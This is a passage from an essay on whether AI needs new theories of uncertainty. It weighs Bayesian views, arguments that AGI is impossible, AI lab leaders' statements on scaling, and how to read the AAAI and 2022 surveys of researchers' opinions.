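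LeCun's proposal avoids a calculation that is usually impossible, but it offers no alternative rules for assigning degrees of belief. It is therefore closer to "new results within the axioms" than to "new axioms". The Tech reports that he has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory working on alternatives to language models, so the proposal should get a serious test.

### Probability as enough, and mathematics as not enough

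Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google DeepMind research leader known for his work on Bayesian methods, takes almost the opposite view of probability. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Zoubin Ghahramani*, he holds that probability theory is the only mathematically consistent framework for reasoning under uncertainty, and that systems must quantify their own ignorance. The familiar arguments for this are Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument, which have the limits described earlier.

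Ghahramani's own field provides a better answer to the balloon than those arguments do. Bayesian nonparametric models let the number of categories grow with the data. In one standard version, after n observations, the probability that the next one belongs to a new category is

α / (n + α)

where α is a number the designer chooses. With 998 recorded objects and α = 2, it is 0.2%, the top of the range that Walley's method gave. To predict how a balloon will behave, the designers must also supply a distribution for what new categories are like. This approach supports the "new results within the axioms" reading.

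In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because no mathematics will be enough to build it. They reason that human intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form a computer could run. In their view, complex systems keep changing, depend on their context and never settle into a fixed distribution, so past samples don't represent their future behaviour.

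Their point about samples is serious, and resembles Knight's. But their conclusion also assumes that a machine can match human abilities only by modelling the system that produces them. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain. Weather is also a complex system, and nobody can forecast it exactly months ahead, but GenCast gives well-calibrated forecasts for several days. Imperfect models may be enough for many tasks, and people manage with them too.

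Landgrebe and Smith's claim doesn't fit any of the three readings, because they expect every approach to fail, including a better theory of probability. By contrast, the embodied AI chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents that match human performance in the physical world.

### What the laboratories expect

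Leaders of the largest AI companies are generally more confident in present methods. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a 2026 interview that he still held the view he set out in 2017 that clever techniques matter much less than computation, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can scale. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise once it covers enough kinds of task, just as training on text generalised once developers moved from narrow collections to text from across the internet.

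The optimists' most persuasive argument about distribution shift is that as training becomes broader, fewer situations fall outside it and the system gets more practice at adapting. The comparison of image classifiers under shift supports this, since foundation models stayed better calibrated than networks trained on a single task. But the trend can't show what happens where no data exist, and text was unusually cheap to collect. Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results someone can score, and these are scarcer for judgment than for programming.

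AI developers don't all agree about scaling. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that they should push it as far as possible, but that one or two further breakthroughs might be necessary. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start another company, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. All these people have a financial interest in their own approach, as do Sutton and LeCun, who have founded companies to pursue theirs.

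### What surveys of researchers measure

AAAI also surveyed researchers, most of them academics, for its 2025 report. About 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. TechSpot described this as doubt about adding more computing power and data to current models, but the survey's wording is vaguer. A respondent could take "current AI approaches" to mean language models alone or everything researchers now do, so someone who expects routine improvements to the algorithms could answer either way.

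The sample is another reason for caution about the 76%. According to AAAI, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Those who chose the AGI questions may also differ from the other respondents.

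In a 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field. The respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. The survey took place before ChatGPT appeared, and opinions may have changed a good deal since then.

Neither result measures opinion on probability theory. The Decoder lists gaps that AAAI's researchers identified in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, and causal reasoning. Engineers might fill any of these gaps without changing the axioms of probability. Among the respondents who answered about reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic methods, such as logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Only 35% of those who answered about embodied AI considered artificial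 evolution, the approach that inspired Lehman's group, a promising route to it.

A researcher can reject scaling and still accept ordinary probability, as Sutton does when he asks for agents that learn continually. Someone who expects scaling to succeed could still prefer to represent the networks' uncertainty with credal sets. Finding out how many researchers think the axioms need replacing would require asking them directly, in a survey that distinguishes an unknown probability from an outcome that nobody has listed.
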